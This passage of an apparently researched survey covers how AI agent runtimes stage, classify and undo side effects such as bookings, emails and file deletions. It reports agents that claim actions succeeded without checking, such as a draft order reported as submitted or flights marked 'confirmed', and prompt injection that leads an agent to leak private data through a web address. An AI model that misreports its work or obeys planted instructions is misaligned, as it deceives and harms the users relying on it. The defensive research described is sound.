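Two further variants scored 3% and 7% at the higher fault rate, so everything except Atomix and checkpoint replay fell to between 0% and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay effectively tied, with 17 and 16 successes out of 30. They also did not differ significantly at the lower fault rate, scoring 59% and 54% over 114 runs each. With no faults, the agent using Atomix solved only 6 of 10 tasks, so its 57% at the higher fault rate may be close to the most that GPT-4.1 could have achieved.

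Atomix's wide lead over the other methods depends on the test conditions. When the researchers injected faults in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix reached 67% and an agent with no protection reached 60%. Real outages often come in bursts, so the benefit in practice may be closer to these seven points. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix's lead over the nearest conventional method, which used locks, a log and rollback, was also smaller on two other benchmarks. Atomix scored 57% against 48% on website tasks with GPT-5, and 37% against 32% on desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. All the alternatives were simplified versions that the researchers wrote themselves.

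These experiments mostly measure recovery from faults. A separate test measured staging directly. In each trial, a workflow queued an email and then had one of five reasons to abort, including a failed tool, a timeout and a validator's veto. The test ran 100 trials for each reason.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, adapted for email | 0 |
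| Locks, a log and rollback, adapted for email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Sagas did badly because they send the email first and can't compensate for it afterwards. Checkpoint replay had matched Atomix at finishing tasks, but it sent emails again when it repeated failed calls, and a developer who looked only at task success would miss that difference.

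Any method that holds the email gets the same result, so the zero is good evidence for staging but weaker evidence for Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage is that it is easier to set up. Its adapters need about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 30 for the locking method and 50 for try-confirm-cancel.

### Cordon checks the whole task

Atomix controls when an effect goes out, but leaves the developer to supply the check on whether the effect is a good idea. Cordon, another research runtime, is designed mainly to perform that check.

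*Cordon* gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them, writes a note about the fix and prepares a Slack message for the engineers. Each step is routine, but the message draws on a summary of logs that contained the key. A filter that looks for the exact key could miss it if the summary had altered or encoded it. Cordon records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can trace the message back to the key.

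Cordon has three main parts:

- *Shadow state* holds changes to local files, much as a BranchFS branch does. The agent sees its own edits, but the real workspace stays the same until commit.
- The *effect outbox* holds messages, network requests and other outside actions. Each entry records the destination, the content, the results it came from, whether it has the necessary approval, and an idempotency key.
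- The *validation engine* checks all of this together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

A crash during release is dangerous because it may be unclear afterward whether a message went out. Cordon resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it leaves a record for someone to investigate.

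Cordon was tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, all 45 effects went through. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before commit, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

This comparison favours Cordon. Its developers wrote the workflows and built the stand-ins, and they tested five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. They crossed these risks with nine kinds of defence, so each workflow faced only one kind of defence, and a company that used several together might stop more than 14. The test shows that a check of the whole task can catch harm that narrower checks miss, but it can't show how often Cordon would catch kinds of failure its developers had not anticipated.

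One of the workflows resembles the clean-up accidents described earlier. An agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder where it had permission to delete, so a sandbox would have allowed the command. Cordon staged the deletions, then discarded them because they exceeded its policy's limit. A similar limit might have caught the September 2026 script, which deleted more than seven times as many files as the developer wanted.

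The researchers also compared Cordon with Git for undoing a failed step. In 15 trials using five recorded failures, they checked whether the task could continue afterwards. Cordon succeeded in all 15, while Git's `restore` command succeeded in none and left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files. A full reset that also removed untracked files worked in 12 trials, but failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

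Cordon did not noticeably hurt performance on harmless tasks. The agent scored 90.0% on part of τ-bench, compared with 87.5% without Cordon, and 100% either way on part of Terminal-Bench. However, approvals added a delay. The average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 when the researchers had every risky workflow approved, and it would take much longer if the person approving were busy in a meeting.

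### Planning on a placeholder

When an agent's email is held, the agent gets only a placeholder reply and may treat "queued" as "sent". *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' errors, lists a similar mistake, in which an agent reports an order as submitted when it is still a draft. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a flight confirmation without checking the page, then added two flights to a real Google Calendar with the status "confirmed".

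Staging creates more chances to make the same error, though neither example involved staging. Weaker models seem especially prone to this error. In *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark of tools that reply late, they often made a call before receiving a result it depended on. Neither *Atomix* nor *Cordon* reports how often agents misread a placeholder, which is a significant gap in the evidence.

The placeholder's wording probably matters. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term *false return* for a call that reports success without having performed the action. A runtime that replied "sent" about a held email would be producing false returns by design. It should tell the agent that the email is queued but not yet sent, and later report what happened to it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a runtime that does this for slow instruments. It tells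 the agent that the operation is still under way, then adds the real result to the conversation when it arrives.

Better wording doesn't help when the agent needs information that only the real action can produce. Trofimov and Novikov give negotiation as an example. An agent that wants to offer a hotel $250 for the $300 room has to make the offer to learn the hotel's answer. Its next step depends on that answer, so the agent could never finish the task if the offer were held until the end.

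Running such actions early can also lead to dirty reads within the agent's own work. Suppose the agent reserves a meeting room under one plan and sends invitations naming that room under another plan. If it then drops the first plan and cancels the room, the invitations are wrong. The runtime should hold the invitations until the reservation is final. Trofimov and Novikov credit Atomix, but not Cordon, with guarding against this.

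### When the facts change during the wait

The longer a runtime holds an effect, the more likely something is to change before the effect goes out. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways of checking for such changes. They used 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database, and changed the data after the agent planned its action but before the action took effect.

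Some of these changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. For example, an agent might plan to put into use a new copy of a dataset that has passed its quality checks. The agent should stop if a later check fails, but go ahead if someone only adds an audit note.

| Check just before the action | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
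| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% |

With no check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. Each of these three checks reduced that to zero for the conditions the researchers had specified. Checking the conditions themselves was clearly best because it didn't block safe actions, but it protects only against problems that someone has thought to write down. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards outside the stated conditions, all five got through.

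Letting the model supply the version number caused a further problem. Phi-4-mini, a small model, often wrote down a different number from the one it had seen. That number sometimes happened to match the new version, so unsafe writes got through in 14.7% of its decisions. The runtime should record the version itself when it serves the data.

Atomix compares version numbers that it records itself, so it avoids that error but can abort a task over a harmless edit. Just before sending the confirmation email, the runtime could instead check that all three bookings are still active and that their dates match the email. This check would be more precise, because a change to the hotel's description would not abort the task.

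### Wrong labels and bad plans

A runtime won't hold back an irreversible effect that is misclassified as reversible. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class in the 500-trial test, Atomix sent 300 invalid emails instead of none. In a separate test of labelling mistakes, 17 of 200 irreversible effects were not held back. Holding any effect whose class is uncertain is therefore safer, although it will sometimes delay a task unnecessarily.

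Even with correct labels, the plan can still be wrong. The researchers gave Atomix 22 tasks whose results broke the task's own rules, and it committed all 22 results. When they added a check for those rules, it committed none. Such a check helps only if the developer can say beforehand what a bad result looks like.

For example, a validator that checks only whether the three bookings agree will approve a trip booked entirely for the wrong day. It also needs to compare the bookings with the traveller's original request, which a second language model could do. Although Rahman and colleagues found that models often misjudge where a failed run went wrong, spotting a wrong date is much easier.

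Even a correct approval covers only what the agent proposed to do. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent asking to change an invoice from "pending" to "paid". The request passes through a tool and a database, and each can report success even if the stored result differs from what the reviewer approved. The runtime should read the invoice back before it lets other work depend on it. This check helps with a database record, which someone can still correct, but an email has already been sent by the time it can be checked.

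Releasing several held effects together is also difficult. Atomix releases them one at a time, and if the second fails permanently, Atomix can't undo the first. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no runtime can solve this unless the tools support a protocol such as try-confirm-cancel. The runtime can at least limit the harm by releasing effects in the same order as a saga, for example a non-refundable payment before the confirmation email.

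## How can a system know beforehand what can be undone?

A runtime can hold back the right effects only if it can identify the ones that can't be undone later. That depends not just on the tool but also on the inputs, the agent's permissions, whether the old state was saved, and how much time has passed. Developers can write these conditions down for software to check before each call. But many tools come with crude labels or none, and when a coauthor reviewed one detailed set of labels, only about half of the ratings matched.

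### Ten common operations

The table gives the strongest protection normally available for ten common agent actions. *Only staged* means the action has no reliable undo, so the system has to hold it back beforehand.

| Operation | Protection | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Update a database row | Atomic, or reversed later | Atomic until the transaction commits. After that, something must have saved the old value, and nobody may have changed the row since. |
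| Edit a file | Reversed | A saved copy exists, and nobody has edited the file since. |
| Delete a file | Reversed | A copy exists somewhere the deletion didn't reach. |
| Make a Git commit | Reversed | It is still the latest commit, nobody else has received it, and it didn't complete a merge. |
| Force push (overwrite a shared Git branch) | Reversed | Someone still has the old commits, and nobody has built on the new ones. |
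| Create a cloud server | Compensated | The agent can delete the server, but the charges so far remain. |
| Change a permission | Reversed | The agent recorded the old setting and can still change it, and nobody has used the new access. |
| Make a payment | Staged or compensated | The seller can place a hold on the card first, or agrees to a refund. |
| Send an email | Only staged | Something holds the message before it leaves. |
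| Delete a backup | Only staged | The provider keeps deleted backups for a recovery period. |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran small experiments on row updates, file edits and Git commits. They found that undo commands that worked in simple cases could fail or erase other people's work when a condition didn't hold.

One tool can belong in several rows, depending on its inputs. A tool that runs SQL can read a record, update it or delete the whole table. Checking the inputs for dangerous words isn't enough, because even a SELECT statement, which normally only reads data, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend lowering a call's risk rating only when it matches a narrow form known to be safe.

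Some actions also take away the permission needed to undo them. An agent that removes its own administrator rights can't give them back.

Whether a deletion can be reversed can depend on whether the files were copied first. *doover 0.1.0*, a small open-source tool, copies files, including those outside the project folder, before an agent's destructive shell commands run, and can restore them afterwards. To do this, the software must detect a destructive command before it runs.

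Whether an action can be undone can also change over time, even if no one calls a tool. A label that marks a hotel booking as cheap to cancel is correct when the agent books the room, but becomes wrong once the hotel's deadline for cheap cancellation passes.

### The labels that tools come with

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let developers label the tools they offer to agents. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four labels related to risk and calls them hints because nothing guarantees they are true.

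| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can destroy or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

None of the four covers reversibility. `destructiveHint` comes closest, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as marking irreversible actions, but the standard defines it differently. Moving a file to the trash removes it from its folder, yet the user can put it back. Sending an email only adds a message to an inbox, so a developer could honestly label the tool non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back.

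A hint also applies to every call the tool receives, so it can't distinguish a harmless SQL query from one that deletes a table. A group of MCP developers, including people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, is considering whether software should determine some labels when the tool is called. That would help honest developers, but a malicious one could still label a deletion tool as read-only, which is why the standard requires applications to distrust hints unless they come from trusted servers.

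In practice, applications mostly ignore the hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what 41 open-source applications and developer kits do by default before calling a tool. In 39 of them, a destructive label made no difference. Some asked the user for approval with or without it, and the rest never asked. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, they also estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, though the uncertainty is large (43–88%).

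The standard's cautious defaults would catch most of these tools if applications followed them. Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools in their sample with 25 applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool would run without approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label declared the tool read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve many more harmless calls. For tools that a keyword scan had wrongly flagged as destructive, applications would ask in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. People who get that many unnecessary requests may well stop reading them, so more precise labels would be useful.

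### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a five-class scale of how hard it would be to recover from an effect, whereas Atomix's classes determine how its runtime handles one.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | In the trip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Comparing fares |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify the user | Editing the itinerary file after saving a copy |
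| R2, compensable | A known action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved | Booking the hotel, which costs $50 to cancel |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Booking a ticket that only airline staff can refund |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation | Sending the confirmation email |

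The budget in R2 suits the trip well. If the traveller agrees beforehand to risk up to $50 in cancellation fees, the agent can book the hotel without interrupting anyone.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

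Suppose an agent working for the hotel mistakenly changes the price of a room on its website from $300 to $30. The agent can restore the old price, but if a customer has already booked at $30, that doesn't cancel the booking, so the change was not fully reversible. A log of changes would have recorded the old price, but the agent would still have needed permission to restore it, and customers could still have seen the wrong price in the meantime.

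The classifier is ordinary code with no language model. It starts with a class for the worst thing a tool can do, then lowers the class if the inputs match a rule for a safer case. A tool it doesn't recognise gets R4 unless trusted MCP hints support a lower class. A developer can also lower an action to R1 by having the system save the old state before each call. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. The classifier doesn't make the backup or check that it is complete.

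Notifications are hard to classify on the scale. Deliberately sending something to an outsider is R4, even if the agent can delete the message later. When a notification is only a side effect, the class depends on the main change. Moving a calendar event could therefore count as restorable even though every guest gets an email about it.

### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using AI to help draft the ratings. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 were in R4, 39 in R3, 18 in R2 and only 31 in R1. The R4 share is high partly because each rating reflects the worst thing the tool can do.

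They then compared these ratings with the tools' own MCP hints, which they could find for 481 tools. They translated each set of hints into a class. Read-only tools became R0, tools that reach outside systems became R4, and the others became R1 or R3 depending on whether they were destructive. The two ratings differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 and the lower class for 33.

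Much of this disagreement comes from the translation. In 81 of the 118 cases, the hints produced R4 and the registry had something lower. The translation treats a tool that reaches an outside system as irreversible, though it isn't necessarily, as a refundable flight shows. It also can't produce R2, because no hint covers compensation. The more worrying cases are 20 tools that the hints would let an agent use without asking but the registry would not. Ten of those were marked read-only in the hints and irreversible in the registry. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the registry is right in every case.

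Their second comparison supports that caution. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The ratings mostly agreed on what is harmless and what is irreversible, but agreed on little in between. R1 is the most important of these classes because it lets an agent change things without asking. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class. If the review is right, an agent following the registry would make many changes it couldn't fully undo.

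The disagreements often came from different assumptions, such as whether outsiders would notice a change or who would carry out the recovery. The AI also made mistakes, such as rating a browser tool as harmless without noticing that it could write a file. The review shows that five definitions and a tool's documentation aren't enough to settle how a tool should be classified. But the review was neither blind nor independent, so 75 out of 148 doesn't measure the registry's accuracy.

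### Would the classes have stopped an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a gate, a program that pauses risky calls for a person's approval. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and marked each call the gate would have paused. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a specific action.

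| Rule for asking | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Same gate, but web reads count as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught every linked action but didn't reduce the number of approval requests. It would have interrupted about one call in five during harmless runs, nine times more in total than the simple rule of asking before every change. Saving files beforehand would have removed only one of those requests.

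The gate caught all 11 extra attack actions because of a rule about web pages. An attacker can trick an agent into opening a web address that contains the user's private data, which sends the data to the site's owner. Opening an address looks like reading, so a rule about changes misses it. The gate treats such a call as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the developer has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi turned this rule off, the gate caught the same number of attack actions as asking before every change, with almost the same number of requests.

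So the test supports keeping track of what an agent has already read, but gives little support for the five classes. Most changes in these runs were presumably R2 or higher, in which case the gate could let few of them through. The test also covers attacks, not agents' own mistakes, and nobody approved or refused the calls.

### Searching for an undo before acting

A class records someone's judgment that an undo exists, but a system could instead look for the undo before letting the agent act. This idea is older than language-model agents. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state.

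Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, tried to have systems learn from experience what can be undone. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a *reset policy* to return an agent to its starting point, and used it to keep the agent out of states it might not be able to leave. Krakovna and colleagues developed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. An agent that broke a vase would lose points because it could not restore the vase. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two situations comes first. If one almost always precedes the other, the change between them is probably irreversible.

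These methods need a lot of practice, which is fine in a simulator, but an agent can't learn about refunds by cancelling thousands of real flights. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have a person write rules about how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for an undo for each one. It gives every undo step u a score φ(u) between 0 and 1:

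| Rule for the action | Score φ(u) |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| The agent can reverse it if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an outside effect, such as a sent message | 0 |

Here w is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule. The score for a whole undo sequence π is that of its weakest step,

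φ(π) = min φ(u) for u in π,

and POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose the rule-writer is fully confident about the trip, so w = 1. Cancelling the flight loses nothing, so that booking scores 1. Cancelling the hotel loses $50 of $300, or about 0.17, so that booking scores 0.83. The two bookings together score 0.83, and POLAR allows them. Adding the confirmation email brings the score to 0, so POLAR blocks the sequence. If the rule-writer were only 90% confident about the hotel, the hotel booking would score 0.75 and POLAR would block it too.

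Scoring by the weakest step prevents several safe actions from hiding one irreversible action, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten hotel bookings with a $50 cancellation fee each would still score 0.83, although cancelling them all would cost $500. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed, and it never runs the undo to see whether it works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, with 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

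| Model | Airline score without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

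POLAR raised the score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. The best current models are far stronger than these, so a strict block would probably hurt them too. In retail, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returning or exchanging items that customers had received. Those actions are hard to undo, but customers had good reason to ask for them.

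Even the airline gains may have little to do with searching for an undo. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, the full version of POLAR raised the score by 0.080. Kang and colleagues then restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087. A weak agent may do better simply because it is blocked from changing bookings. The score measures finished tasks rather than harm, so it can't show whether POLAR prevented any damage.

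I expect the search to be more useful for deciding when to ask for the user's consent. POLAR has a mode that asks instead of blocking, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records of the results conflicted.

### A ratio for the whole task

A developer may also want to know how forgiving a task is before the agent starts. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged (I), those with an exact undo (R), those the agent can compensate for (K) and irreversible ones (X). They define the *reversibility ratio* of a task T as the share of its available tools, A_T, that belong to the two safest classes:

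ρ(T) = (number of tools in A_T that are I or R) / (number of tools in A_T)

Suppose the trip agent has eight tools. Three search for flights, hotels and cars, one edits the itinerary file, three make bookings, and one sends email. The first four are safe, so the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5.

Zhai and colleagues predict that tasks with a lower ratio, ρ, are harder to adapt when the user's wishes change. In a run of n steps, they expect at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that would be costly or impossible to undo. For a 20-step trip with a ratio of 0.5, that means at least 10. This minimum holds only if unsafe tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as of its available tools. If the agent makes 16 searches and 4 bookings, only the 4 bookings would be costly or impossible to undo. Since most agent turns leave nothing to undo, the formula will often overstate the problem.

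Their experiment partly supports the prediction. DeepSeek-V3 carried out simulated tasks such as planning an event, and the user changed the request partway through. The agent then rolled back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for what it had done since, and continued. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. In other runs, used for comparison, the agent had the revised request from the start.

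| Reversibility ratio | Request changed midway | Revised request from the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

Changing the request did little harm when every action was safe (a ratio of 1), and much more when some were not. Below a ratio of 1, however, the harm shrank as the ratio fell, contrary to the prediction. This may be because the user's change arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so the agent usually had one action to undo no matter how many unsafe tools it had.

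The ratio is still useful for choosing an agent's tools. If the trip agent could only place free holds on flights, hotels and cars, leaving the traveller to confirm them, seven of its eight tools would be safe and the ratio would rise to 0.875.

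## Should the model or fixed code run the recovery?

A label can show that a hotel booking is cancellable for $50, but a person, a model or a program still has to cancel it. Doing so involves four separate decisions:

1. *Is something wrong?* A failed car booking returns an error that any program can recognise. A hotel booked for the wrong night returns a success message.
2. *Which action compensates?* A developer can declare beforehand that the tool `cancel_hotel` reverses `book_hotel`.
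3. *With what inputs?* The cancellation needs the reference number that the hotel returned.
4. *May it run?* Cancelling costs $50, and the traveller may never have agreed to that.

Fixed code is better for the second and third decisions whenever someone has written down the answers. A model is most useful for mistakes that produce no error message and for harm nobody foresaw. The fourth decision is about permission, and neither a model's confidence nor a developer's list of undo commands can settle it.

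Most agents today have no fixed code for any of this. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) surveyed 38 harnesses and runtimes (the software that runs an agent) and 12 research systems. None of the 38 offered saga-style compensation. Two cleaned up only their own records after a failed step. Three of the research systems had tested compensation for outside effects.

### Letting models write the compensations

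Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, give nearly all of this work to language models. Their system handles a trip as follows:

1. A person plans the itinerary and approves it, along with a budget and preferences.
2. Models divide the task into steps and work out which steps depend on which. For each step, they write one agent to perform it, a second to compensate for it, and a format for the log.
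3. SagaLLM checks the structure, the constraints and the compensations, and revises the workflow until it passes.
4. During the task, a separate validation agent checks each output before it commits. If a check fails, a coordinator compensates for the affected steps in reverse order of dependence, and SagaLLM makes a new plan.

A person gets involved again only if SagaLLM can't find a plan that works. This design is attractive because developers don't have to write compensations for every possible trip. The separate validator also makes sense because agents often misjudge their own errors.

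In March 2025, Chang and Geng tried four models on planning problems from the REALM-Bench benchmark. In one problem, a family has to be home for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., but the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30. In another, friends are running errands before a wedding when an accident triples travel times around the airport. Pat had already picked up two passengers at the airport by then, but DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat setting off for the airport again.

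An agent that forgets a completed drive could also forget a completed booking, and then it wouldn't know to cancel it. SagaLLM guards against this by recording finished actions outside the conversation, where replanning can't change them. It then applies a disruption only to what is left:

new travel time = time elapsed + M × time remaining,

where M is the factor by which travel slows down. If a 40-minute drive is 10 minutes old when traffic triples, it will take 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

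These cases are good evidence for keeping a log that the model can't rewrite, but weak evidence for letting models write compensations. The tasks only involved planning schedules, so there were no purchases to refund. Chang and Geng discuss the cases one by one and don't report how often SagaLLM succeeded. They credit only SagaLLM with handling the traffic alert correctly, although OpenAI's o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time. They leave it to future work to prove that the generated compensation code is correct.

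Kang and colleagues object that people can audit a rollback in SagaLLM or in STRATUS, a cloud-repair system with its own undo agent, only after it has run. This is slightly overstated for SagaLLM, which writes its compensations before the task starts, though its process doesn't require a person to read them.

### Following a log

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), a system by Perera and colleagues, moves more of the work into fixed code. Its failure handler retries, then looks for an alternative, then compensates. To make compensation possible, RAC places a small program between the agent and its tools. The program logs every call before running it and adds the result afterwards.

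RAC also needs *compensation pairs*, which link a tool to the tool that reverses it, and a rule for finding the reversing tool's inputs. Developers can declare both when they set up the agent, and can also declare a pair in the tool's MCP description, where every agent that uses the tool can find it. If nobody has declared them, RAC gets them from a language model.

When the car booking fails permanently, the log contains the flight, the hotel and their reference numbers. RAC uses the log to determine which calls depended on others, and compensates for the dependent calls first. If the agent had also booked an airport transfer to match the flight, RAC would cancel the transfer before the flight. RAC stops at the first compensation that fails, as Cloudflare's Workflows does.

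Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent, and with a plain agent whose prompt explained how to recover. SagaLLM's published code didn't work for them and its developers didn't reply, so they tested a version they had repaired. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On five REALM-Bench tasks, RAC took 14 to 32 seconds and 9,000 to 33,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 106 to 646 seconds and 52,000 to 250,000 tokens. Perera and colleagues report that RAC improves on model-based recovery by 1.5 to 8 times or more in both time and tokens. However, the plain agent also solved all five tasks, in about the same time and with about as many tokens as RAC.

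RAC didn't always use less time or fewer tokens than SagaLLM either. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, RAC took 58 seconds to SagaLLM's 32 and used 76% more tokens. But RAC completed 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2%. The benchmark scored them almost equally because it also counts a task as passed if the agent declines it and leaves no side effects.

The five REALM-Bench tasks described possible failures in advance. Perera and colleagues added three tasks with unexpected failures and repeated those three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table shows how many out of three runs succeeded.

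| Surprise failure | Model | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

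RAC did best overall, but three runs per cell is very few. With permanent machine failures, the stronger model did as well without RAC as with it. The flight task is closest to the trip example, since the agent has to cancel two good bookings after a third fails. No method managed this with GPT-5.4. With Gemini, RAC recorded 15 compensations on the task, although even three runs should have needed only six.

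These failures aren't clear evidence against fixed code, because a language model was choosing RAC's compensations and inputs. Perera and colleagues also tried RAC with hand-written pairs on the two machine tasks and the five ordinary ones, and it succeeded every time. They report no result with hand-written pairs for the flight task, where it would have been most informative.

When the machines failed permanently and the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits, it replanned ten times, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. This is the strongest evidence against leaving recovery to a planning model. In a simulation that only wastes computation, but with real bookings each compensation could carry a fee. Any recovery system should have a fixed limit on how many compensations it may run, whoever designs them.

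### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as a print command, have no opposite, and stopping with an error each time would disrupt ordinary work. They suggest a later version could let the user decide, or ask a model whether the tool changes anything.

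RAC treats a call with no compensating tool as harmless, which is wrong for the actions that matter most. Email has no compensating tool, so if the agent had already sent the traveller's confirmation, RAC would treat that as harmless too. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible by default. RAC could adopt some of that caution without interrupting anyone by finishing the rollback and listing every call it couldn't reverse.

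RAC also compensates for everything the agent has done, even if only part of it needs undoing. *DART* (2026) describes a more selective approach, also in fixed code. The code identifies the failed step, then checks whether rolling it back would invalidate later committed work or mean going back past an irreversible effect. The approach is built for agents whose steps follow an explicit structure, so it would be harder to apply to one that chooses its steps as it goes.

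### Harm that nobody prepared for

Some mistakes have no ready-made compensation. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A compensating action declared in advance could delete the message, but the agent in the example also checks who can still open the file, posts it in the right channel and explains the error to the people concerned. The best argument for using a model is that a developer would struggle to write down that sequence for every possible leak.

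Li and colleagues studied what people want from such a recovery by asking 230 people with programming skills to choose between pairs of written plans for invented incidents, 1,130 comparisons in all. People preferred plans that were quick and stuck to the main problem. With the other ratings equal, an extra point on a five-point scale for speed or focus raised the odds of choosing a plan by almost 30%, while an extra point for thoroughness lowered them by 27%.

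The raters often disagreed, however. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If people chose each plan half the time, a kappa of 0.15 would mean they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, though some of it may come from carelessness or confusion, since the raters were paid to read about made-up companies. Either way, a model trained on the average preference will often choose a repair that a particular user would not, which is a good reason to ask the user when there is time.

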